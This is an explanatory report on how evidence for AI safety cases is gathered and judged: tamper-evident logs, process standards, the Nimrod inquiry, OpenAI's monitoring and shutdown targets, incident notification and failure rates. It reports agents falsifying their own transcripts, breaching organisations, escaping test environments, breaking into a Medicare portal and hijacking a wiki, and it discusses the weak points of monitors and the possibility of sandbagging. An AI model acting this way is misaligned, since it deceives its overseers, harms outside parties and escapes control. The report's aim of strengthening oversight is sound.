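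| Record | What a reviewer wants to learn from it | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data versions | Is the tested model the released one, and what went into it? | An identifier for the model file, a list of training datasets, the permission file of 4 May |
| Test configuration | Under what conditions did the agent produce these results? | Prompts, tools, token budget, network access, scoring program |
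| Log custody | Who could have changed the trajectories between the run and the review? | Storage location, accounts with write access, each transfer |
| Review comments | What did reviewers object to, and what happened next? | "The recorder misses background processes", with the engineer's reply |
| Approvals | Who accepted the remaining risk, and for which version? | A dated signature on version 3.2 |
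| Exceptions | Which rules did somebody waive, why, and until when? | A two-week permission to keep using an old recorder |

Exceptions are probably the easiest of these to lose. If an engineer widens the agent's permissions for one afternoon to finish an urgent job and then restores them, the permission file looks the same before and after. A reviewer would need a separate record of the change to know that the agent spent four hours outside the conditions of the case.

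Version records can be very reliable if they include a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit fingerprint, and changing a single number in the model gives a completely different one. If the testers and the release engineers each hash their model file and get the same value, they have the same file for all practical purposes. A company that rents a supplier's model over the internet never holds the file, so it can record only the version name the supplier reports.

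### How a tamper-evident log works

Logs keep growing, so one fingerprint isn't enough. The usual solution is a hash chain. The logging program starts with a fixed value, h₀. When the first event occurs, it writes the entry e₁ and computes h₁ from h₀ and e₁ together. It then computes h₂ from h₁ and the second entry, and so on. In general,

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i),

where H is the hash function. Each hash therefore depends on its own entry and, through the previous hash, on every entry before it.

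Suppose entry 812 records that the agent opened the password file, and somebody later changes the entry to record a test file instead. An auditor who recomputes the chain from h₀ gets the stored values for the first 811 entries and a different value at 812. The editor could replace h₈₁₂ with the correct hash for the false entry, but then the mismatch would appear at 813, because the program computed h₈₁₃ from the old h₈₁₂. To hide the edit, the editor has to recompute every hash from 812 to the end.

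A computer can do that almost instantly, so a chain kept entirely on the developer's own machines gives little protection against the developer. The remedy is to send the latest hash regularly to somebody outside the developer's control. A rewritten chain would end in a different hash from the one that person holds. The outside copy also exposes anyone who deletes the last entries, because the shortened chain would otherwise still be valid. If the program sends a hash every hour, an editor can still rewrite any entries made since the last hash was sent.

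Write-once storage instead blocks any edit or deletion for a set period. Its protection depends on who administers the system and whether that person can change the period. A developer can use both methods.

Neither method can prove that the log is complete. If the agent starts a background process that the recorder doesn't capture, there is no entry to hash, and the chain remains unbroken. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the recorder numbers only the events it captures, so a missed event leaves no gap. An auditor has to compare the log with a record from another source, such as the network firewall.

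A hash chain also can't prove that an entry was true when the program wrote it. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified commands or outputs in their own transcripts, and a hash chain would preserve those false entries just as it preserves true ones. The program that writes the log should therefore run where the agent can't reach it.

### Configuration records that are wrong

An entry can also be false because its writer was mistaken. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had believed these evaluations were isolated, but the configuration was wrong, in some cases as far back as April. Anadolu Agency's report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, adds that a malicious package Mythos 5 put on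 PyPI, the public library of Python software, ran on 15 systems.

If the test records from those months listed the environments as isolated, an auditor would have found that the records matched the test plan. To find the fault, somebody had to try to open a connection from inside the environment, and a single attempt might not be enough. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got limited internet access through a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. An engineer who had only tried to load a web page from that environment might well have concluded that it was isolated.

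OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet and escape from its training environments. A dated log of failed attempts is much better evidence of isolation than a configuration file. But these attempts are still a capability test, so the next model may find a route that these models missed, and a model could deliberately hold back.

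### Whether the records support the conclusion

A log can be complete and accurate and still lack a fact that a reviewer needs. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) starts from an incident reported in December 2025, in which the AI coding tool Antigravity wiped a drive. The damage was obvious, but an investigator would also have to establish who authorised the action, which policy applied and why the agent acted. Many logging systems don't keep enough information to answer those questions.

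DEMM-Bench is a benchmark of 64 synthetic cases, each containing the records of one decision by an agent. Solozobov took eight kinds of record, including provenance graphs, signed delegations of authority and hash-chained logs of tool calls, and produced each in eight conditions. One was complete, and in the other seven something was missing or inconsistent, such as the policy, the delegation, the model version or the identity of whoever acted. Solozobov then used fixed rules to label each case for eight properties, including who acted, on whose authority, and what the agent was allowed to do. A case counts as sufficient only if the records establish every property that the question requires.

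Five simple checks judged each case. The main measure is the overclaim rate:

overclaim rate = insufficient cases judged sufficient / all cases judged.

Two checks, one that looked only for a trace linked to the decision and one that looked only for a record in a valid format, each overclaimed in 48 of the 64 cases (75%). A third check, which accepted any signed ledger entry, hash-chained record or similar item, overclaimed in 32 cases (50%). It passed all eight cases with no policy and all eight with no delegation. Two stricter checks, a four-part checklist and a validator for each kind of record, passed only the eight complete cases.

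The percentages are almost no guide to how often real records fall short. Solozobov made 56 of the 64 cases insufficient, so a check that passed everything would have been wrong 87.5% of the time, and a check that doesn't examine a field can't detect that it is missing. No human reviewer decided the labels, and the perfect agreement in the results is between two mechanical passes of the same rules. The stricter checks' perfect scores are also somewhat suspect. Solozobov argues that a full checklist of documents can still lack the policy in force, but the checklist didn't make that mistake in any of the 64 cases.

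Solozobov's own scoring program never overclaimed, but it classified only 56% of the individual properties correctly. It did worst, at 25%, on the boundary of the action (what somebody requested, what the rules allowed and what the agent did). The coding agent's claim is about that boundary. A trajectory may show that the agent opened a file at 14:02, but a reviewer can't tell whether this was forbidden unless the log also records which permission file was in force then.

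### The dispute over process standards

Under some safety standards, a good development process also counts as evidence that the product is safe. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. At the highest, a safety function that operates continuously should fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. The standard recommends software development techniques for each level, with stricter ones at higher levels. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sorts software into levels by how serious a failure would be and sets more objectives for the more serious levels.

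The standards take this approach because testing can't confirm such low rates. Engineers can inspect a development process in a few months, but to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 million hours, they would have to run it for about 300 million hours (some 34,000 years) without a failure.

In *Software Safety: Why Is There No Consensus?* (2001), John McDermid and David Pumfrey of the University of York objected that following the prescribed techniques does not show that software achieves the corresponding failure rate. Showing this would take failure data from many systems built at each level, and at one failure in 100 million hours there are very few failures to count. Similarly, the US National Academies committee that wrote *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) wanted developers to state explicit claims about their software and support them with direct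 evidence. The committee considered a rigorous process necessary to keep that evidence trustworthy, but did not consider it proof of dependability.

This objection is stronger against IEC 61508 than against DO-178C, which does not assign a failure rate to a software level. A strict process does find and remove faults, as its defenders can point out, but the faults found and fixed are then better evidence than a certificate that a review took place.

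The most convincing defence of process records gives up the claim about failure rates and treats the records as backing evidence for the tests. A small calculation shows how much they can contribute. Let *a* be a reviewer's confidence in the claim if the 2,000 trajectories are valid evidence about the released agent, and *b* the confidence if they are worthless. If *q* is the probability that they are valid, the reviewer's overall confidence is

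C = q·a + (1 − q)·b.

Suppose *a* is 95% and *b* is 60%. With poor records and *q* at 50%, the reviewer's confidence is 77.5%. With good records and *q* at 90%, it rises to 91.5%. Even perfect records would raise it only to 95%, because better custody doesn't make the tests more thorough.

Process standards provide even weaker direct evidence of safety for AI systems than for aircraft. Aviation has decades of experience with aircraft whose software developers followed its standards. Nobody has comparable experience linking a particular way of training a language model to how the model later behaves.

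### The Nimrod safety case

Approvals can also contradict the records they are supposed to be based on. On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe aboard XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

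The Ministry of Defence had contracted BAE Systems to write the aircraft's safety case, and the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard around the hot pipe was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company nevertheless gave the ministry's project team and QinetiQ, its safety adviser, the misleading impression that the work was complete.

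In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place in a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The ministry accepted the case with little review or challenge, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

The hazard record correctly listed the fatal hazard as still open, but the case was wrongly approved. A rule against approving a case with an open hazard would have blocked this sign-off, although somebody under pressure might have marked the hazard as closed. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and a better form would not have changed that assumption.

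Audits might have caught the problem, but Haddon-Cave complained that audits of safety cases tend to examine process rather than substance. He cited a former railway inspector who had told an earlier inquiry that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice. The engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

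He also passed on a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, about safety cases that describe all identified hazards as "acceptably mitigated" but cite a hazard log where the position is less simple. An AI developer could easily do the same by claiming to have resolved every red-team finding. In the issue tracker, "resolved" might mean that an engineer fixed the problem, a manager accepted it, or the ticket closed automatically after 90 days without activity.

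Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short and having the services write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Only part of this advice suits AI. A developer that writes the case for its own model has an interest in a favourable conclusion, much as the manufacturer that wrote the Nimrod's did. A company that uses the model knows its own working conditions better, but often can't see the developer's training and testing records.

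### OpenAI's guidelines for frontier training

Two months after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026). The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Safety cases usually come later. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), for example, ties them to the decision to deploy a system. Starting earlier is sensible because a model that can run code and use tools may do damage well before anyone deploys it.

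OpenAI wants developers to keep transcripts from training, evaluation and internally deployed agents in a form that nobody can alter, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives write-once storage accounts as an example. Such storage would protect a transcript once it is saved, but would not correct one that an agent had already falsified.

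When the safety case is complete, another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk. Nobody had that job on the Nimrod safety case. The training team has to respond to the report, and a reviewer could later use the report and response to see which objections the team answered with new evidence. A series of dissenting reports with no serious objections would be a warning sign.

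The case then goes to the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. An approval is stronger evidence when the reviewer has the power to refuse it, as well as the time and standing to object.

The guidelines also call for monitoring that catches nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, with a time limit for responding to priority alerts. If nobody acknowledges an alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically instead of continuing unattended. But an engineer can acknowledge an alert without investigating it, so the record should include what the engineer found.

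IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* a recommendation that developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. Without such a record, a developer could withdraw the model and still be training on its output. The Indian Express reports another recommendation, that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A record of what each grader could see would help check that nobody had trained the model against its reasoning text.

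OpenAI presented much of this as an ambition. In September, it wrote that structured documentation "should be required" before a frontier training run continues and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. 卜 reports that OpenAI was already applying the recommendations internally, which could mean anything from a pilot to a binding rule.

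Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes some monitoring that OpenAI already had in place in August. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An agent could therefore have continued for about an hour, and a person had to decide to stop it.

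By 18 November, OpenAI was describing more of its plans as things it already did. It stated that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review to advance to each new stage, from research to internal use to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work also stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. This automatic stop covers only that event, whereas September's rule covered every unacknowledged priority alert. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has also built Control Room, a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The 35 seconds exclude the time needed to notice the problem and decide to give the instruction, which could take far longer under the August arrangements.

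These are OpenAI's descriptions of its own practice. A reviewer would want the records behind them, such as a dissenting report with the team's reply, or a log showing when each alert arrived and when somebody responded. Two decisions are evidence that OpenAI will stop work when something goes wrong. It halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the DNS failure, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests. But neither was a case of one reviewer stopping a run that everybody else wanted to continue, which is what the veto is for.

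The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the guidelines a "good aspirational list" but doubted that carrying out all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would extend the veto to the board and technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management. He would also count as an incident any forbidden act that a model intends or attempts, even if a safeguard prevents it or the model gives up. If only successful violations count, a training run in which the model tried and failed to escape 50 times could have the same empty incident log as a run in which it never tried.

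## Organisational evidence from staffing, authority and incident response

Organisational evidence concerns whether the developer can and will do what the assurance case relies on. The coding agent's case depends on somebody reading the monitor's alerts, recognising a real one and stopping the agent, even at night or when a customer is waiting. The evidence covers the number and skill of the staff, their authority to stop work, their incentives, their channels for raising objections, and their performance in drills and real incidents.

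Organisational evidence is easy to confuse with process evidence because both concern people. Suppose a security reviewer signed the approval for version 3.2 of the agent. Her dated signature is process evidence, while her workload that week (eleven other reviews) and her freedom to refuse are organisational evidence. If her manager could have overruled her without giving a reason, her signature is much weaker evidence, but a reader couldn't tell this from the signed approval alone.

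### Staff, and the work they have to cover

Headcount is the simplest measure of staffing. Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI were still at the company. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. That could mean fewer people doing the work, or the same people under different managers. A company can also easily inflate its headcount by including anybody who spends an hour a week on safety.

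It's more useful to compare staff time with the work that staff have to monitor. Suppose one engineer handles the coding agent's alerts, which arrive at random and take 15 minutes each on average. If λ is the number of alerts per hour and *s* the average handling time in hours, the engineer is busy for a fraction ρ = λs of the time. In the simplest queueing model, with highly variable handling times and alerts taken in order, the average wait before the engineer looks at an alert is

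W = s·ρ / (1 − ρ).

At two alerts an hour, ρ is 0.5 and the average wait is 15 minutes. At three alerts an hour, ρ is 0.75 and the average wait triples to 45 minutes. A developer that promises to look at every alert within 30 minutes could therefore break that promise because more teams began using the agent. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes at least 4.2 engineers working 40-hour weeks, before accounting for holidays and illness.

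A developer can improve its ratio of staff to alerts by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor will then miss more real violations. A reviewer should therefore ask for the monitor's recall, measured with planted violations, alongside the staffing figures.

Safety staff also need computing power. In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Reporters later found that the team never received that share. A record of the computing power a team used is much better evidence than an announced budget.

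### Authority, incentives and dissent

OpenAI's planned veto over training runs would give named people the authority to stop one. The best evidence of such authority is a case in which someone used it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff paused access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures during limited internal use that existing tests had not caught. They built new tests and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access. This is evidence of a willingness to interrupt work, though pausing a limited internal trial is a much smaller sacrifice than withdrawing a product. A company could also build up an impressive list of pauses that required little sacrifice. A reviewer should find out who wanted each piece of work to continue and what they lost because of the delay.

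The authority to stop an AI system also depends on a mechanism that works. The Tom's Hardware article *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

Documenting channels for dissent is easier than assessing how well they work. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers AI safety concerns, lists retaliation as misconduct and asks staff to report even if they are unsure. Contract workers should go to their own employer first unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. A contractor who notices something odd in a model's transcripts might therefore have to report it to a staffing agency. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that since September any employee may also flag a suspected case of model misbehaviour for review, and that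 an employee who is overruled on disclosure can escalate to senior leadership.

A reviewer can check how many reports staff made, what share changed a decision, how long staff waited for an answer, and whether the people who reported still worked there a year later. A count of zero could mean that nothing was wrong or that nobody dared to object, and management can raise the count by encouraging trivial reports. The reporting policy may also omit strong incentives to stay quiet. Until 2024, for example, OpenAI made departing employees sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned, which a reviewer would not have learned from the company's reporting rules.

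A concern also has to reach someone who understands it and can act on it. In late May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the affected service, which happened to clear the board. Cybersecurity tests then resumed. OpenAI later found that the leaders who handled detection and response in July had not known about the board or understood the significance of the agents' communication.

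That episode also shows the weakness of counting overdue corrective actions. Each repair could have appeared in an issue tracker as finished on time, even though nobody yet understood the larger problem. A manager can also keep an action from counting as overdue by moving its deadline or splitting it into smaller tasks. A reviewer should check the original deadlines and test whether the repair prevents the original fault.

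### OpenAI's 30-minute targets

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) specifies the company's two 30-minute targets, one for issuing an alert and one for pausing the work. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can conclusively establish in time that the alert is false.

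Under the second target, a team that is uncertain should stop the work. This is a sensible default, because the people who want to continue have to show that the alert is wrong, but it is weaker if the pause is optional. SecurityWeek reported that responders "are required to pause", which is firmer than OpenAI's wording, so an assurance case that relied on SecurityWeek's report would overstate the commitment.

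The starting point of the first 30 minutes matters even more, because they begin when the monitoring system surfaces the activity, which may be long after the agent acted. During the Hugging Face incident, before these targets existed, the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. According to Fortune, an internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert only on 19 July, and staff traced the attack to their own agents on 20 July. Even if OpenAI had acknowledged that alert within a minute, it would have done so almost a week after the attack's peak ended.

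The average time to acknowledge an alert doesn't account for faults that trigger no alert. In November 2025, a configuration error made OpenAI start losing some of the audit logs that its business customers rely on. A separate fault disrupted the monitoring, and the company had no alert for a fall in the number of logs. It opened an incident on 19 February 2026, after customers complained. For about three months, there were no alerts about this fault from which to calculate an average, and a dashboard could easily have displayed that as a clean record.

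Monitoring is also limited by which runs it covers. Before August, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the new system is compulsory for reinforcement learning and for evaluations with tools. After concluding on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so there will be pressure to leave out cases that seem safe.

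Responders can meet the second target by hastily marking alerts as false, and a median response time can hide the worst cases. If they acknowledge nine alerts after two minutes each and the tenth after nine hours, the median is two minutes. The developer should report the slowest responses and any unanswered alerts, and have someone other than the original responders re-examine a sample of the alerts marked false.

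Unannounced drills are a better test. The developer can plant a realistic alert at three in the morning and measure how long somebody takes to stop the agent. A few successes prove little, because responders who would mishandle one alert in ten would still have about a 35% chance of passing ten independent drills in a row. According to the blogger Alex Goryachev, OpenAI told members of Congress on 2 September that it was working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. That would remove the wait for a person but make the safety case depend more heavily on the monitor.

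### The Medicare portal

The time a developer takes to notify an affected party shows how it responds once it knows that its system has harmed or endangered somebody else. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. The agent had been assigned to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

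| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team sees the email | 84 |
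| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

The first 54 days are mainly evidence about detection. OpenAI found the intrusion in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so no alert had prompted anyone to stop the agent in June. The next 29 days reflect worse on the organisation, because the security team already knew about the intrusion. The dates alone can't show whether the delay came from technical checks, legal review, a shortage of staff or a lack of urgency. But the vulnerability remained open throughout, and the portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI documented the problem.

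The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), and Services Australia rated the incident as low impact. But OpenAI couldn't have been certain in advance that the harm would be small, and its slow notification is poor evidence that it would be quick in a more serious case. In October, the company admitted that its response had not been good enough, which is welcome, but a reviewer would learn more from how quickly it reports the next incident.

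The agency was responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42am to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. A measure of notification time should run until a named person at the affected organisation confirms that they have read the message, because one that stops when the developer sends it would miss this delay. OpenAI could also have found a telephone number for a government portal.

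Time to public disclosure is a poorer measure because the affected party may want to keep the incident quiet. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. A minister's staff had just read about OpenAI's new disclosure targets and were worried that the company might disclose the breach first.

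Those targets, from 16 September, are six business days for incidents ready for disclosure and twelve for those needing a minor investigation. According to Fried and Sabin, complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer. The Medicare breach would probably have counted as a complex case, so OpenAI could meet both targets without responding any faster to a similar breach.

Definitions can also keep an incident out of the figures. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose that a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site, although unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. OpenAI said the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported (The Business Times, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*). A company that measures its response time only for "security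 incidents" would leave this one out of its average.

### Whether safety climate predicts accidents

All these measures can look good in a company whose staff believe that management doesn't want to hear bad news. Workplace researchers use the term "safety climate" for employees' shared perceptions of how much priority safety is given. They usually measure it with questionnaires and compare the answers with accident records.

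In *Workplace Safety*, a meta-analysis of earlier studies, Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) found a correlation of about −0.39 between a group's shared safety climate and its accidents and injuries. The correlation with an individual worker's own perception of the climate was only about −0.14. Squaring these figures shows that, assuming a straight-line relationship, the group measure accounts for about 15% of the variation in accidents and the individual measure for about 2%. The group result is respectable for a questionnaire, but the individual result suggests that one employee's opinion of the climate, favourable or not, is a weak predictor.

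The direction of causation between safety climate and injuries is uncertain. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis, found that injuries predicted an organisation's later safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. People who have just seen a colleague get hurt may think less of management. The meta-analysis also found that perceived management commitment to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries among the components of safety climate.

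These results apply only weakly to AI laboratories. The workers in such studies can often protect themselves by following a rule or wearing a harness, and they are the ones who get hurt if they don't. At an AI laboratory, the people answering the questionnaire are rarely the ones harmed, and a model can misbehave even if everyone follows the rules. There are also too few laboratories to test the relationship directly, since detecting a correlation of −0.39 with the usual 80% chance of success would take about 50 laboratories with comparable accident records.

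The rate of minor injuries may also be a poor predictor of disasters. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had relied on injury rates to judge process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases). Workers were having fewer everyday accidents, but BP could infer little from this about the risk of an explosion.

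Surveys can still alert a reviewer to a problem, particularly if answers differ sharply between teams or fall after a reorganisation. But managers can skew the results by choosing the date, discouraging honest answers by making people identifiable, or surveying only the staff who remain. Suppose 14 members of a team of 30 feel unable to object and the other 16 feel free to. If the 14 resign, the team loses nearly half its members, but the share who feel free to object rises from 53% to 100%.

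### Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's reply

Surveys omit former employees, some of whom have a lot to say. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and published an essay in *The Atlantic*, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express.

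Robinson objects to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying it starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wants AI companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields and, before building much more capable models, to develop the science needed to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. He argues that AI laboratories have far less redundancy than nuclear power and aviation, which rely on layers of protection so that no single failure causes a disaster.

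OpenAI replied that it is working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch problems earlier in training. It also said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

Some evidence supports OpenAI's reply, because the company did pause training and withhold a model in 2026. But several of the pauses came after agents had escaped their test environments, which fits Robinson's description of a company that acts once something has gone wrong. GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example for OpenAI, since the company withheld it because of test results. The two sides are also partly answering different questions, since a company can be willing to stop after a warning and still take too many risks before one arrives.

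Robinson had an unusually good view of the launches, but he is one person, and employees who are content with the culture seldom resign and publish their reasons. His most useful claims are those a reviewer can check. According to Tom's Hardware, he thought that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental shift in the company's thinking, but that the pace made this next to impossible. A reviewer could find out how often a safety objection delayed one of the 12 launches, how long reviewers had to read the evidence, and what happened to those who objected. Mint also reports the departure of OpenAI's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, and the dismissal of three researchers over sensitive information. These reports establish turnover, but whether it reflects on the culture depends on why each person left.

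### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks companies whose models pose systemic risks (severe, large-scale risks) to define who is responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and independently checking those risks. It also asks them to give those people adequate staff, money, information and computing power.

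Under the Code, signatories should also promote a "healthy risk culture". The suggested signs include leaders who explain the company's safety framework, staff who can challenge decisions, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Others are anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use and managers act on, and an absence of retaliation. These signs are sensible, but the Code sets no minimum number of safety staff and no pass mark for a survey, so two companies with very different cultures could both claim to comply.

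The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Two of them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, are five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Both periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a slow investigation also delays the deadline. The hijacking of the German wiki does not clearly fit either category.

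OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the company's public summary under the Code, gives the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes. It describes an incident response plan, response teams and the channels through which staff, users and regulators can report a problem. It gives no staffing numbers or response times, so a reviewer could learn from it who should act but not whether they have the capacity to do so. It also lists the Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to the framework. OpenAI has dissolved the Preparedness team, so a reviewer should ask who holds that post now and how many people report to them.

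## Operational evidence from failure rates in deployment

Operational evidence is the record of how a system behaves in real use. The tasks are real and give an agent fewer signs that it is being tested. The main item is usually a failure rate, such as the coding agent's rate of forbidden actions in its first 50,000 live tasks. The company calculates this rate by dividing the number of failures by the exposure, which is the amount of use over which it counts them. The difficult steps are defining a failure, measuring the exposure, detecting the failures, and stating how uncertain the result is.

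### Defining a failure and counting exposure

Suppose the 50,000 tasks involved two million tool calls. In 40 tasks, the agent tried once to do something its permission file forbids. The operating system blocked 34 of these attempts but let 6 through because of a faulty setting, and one of the 6 damaged live data.

| Definition of a failure | Failures | Per 10,000 tasks | Per million tool calls |
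|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts a forbidden action | 40 | 8 | 20 |
| The agent completes a forbidden action | 6 | 1.2 | 3 |
| The action causes damage | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The company has claimed that the agent will make no forbidden tool call, so all 40 attempts count against the claim. If the company reports only the attempts that caused damage, the agent looks 40 times as safe.

The unit of exposure matters most when the system changes. If the next version takes on tasks that need four times as many tool calls and oversteps equally often per call, its rate per task will be about four times as high. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a similar choice in aviation. Flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour.

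The definition of failure can also change how two models compare. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports an experiment with 90 prompts and 9,000 responses per model. The researchers estimated each model's failure probability under several definitions and multiplied it by a volume of use to get the expected number of incidents. The ratios between the models' failure rates varied with the definition, because the broader definitions also counted failures to refuse, gibberish or both.

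Somebody then has to decide whether each event was a failure, which is harder when a safeguard has intervened. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or overrides it. If the car brakes and nothing happens, that does not show that braking was necessary. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on the model used. Similarly, the coding agent's log records 34 blocked attempts but not what the agent would have done next if they had succeeded.

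The last step is to state the uncertainty. Six completed actions in 50,000 tasks is a rate of 1.2 per 10,000, but if the failures were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.6. A reviewer who sees only the rate of 1.2 might approve the agent for a customer who can tolerate no more than 2 per 10,000.

### What a clean record can show

If the company finds no forbidden actions, the estimated rate is zero. That doesn't justify believing the true rate is zero, so it's more useful to calculate how high the true rate could be.

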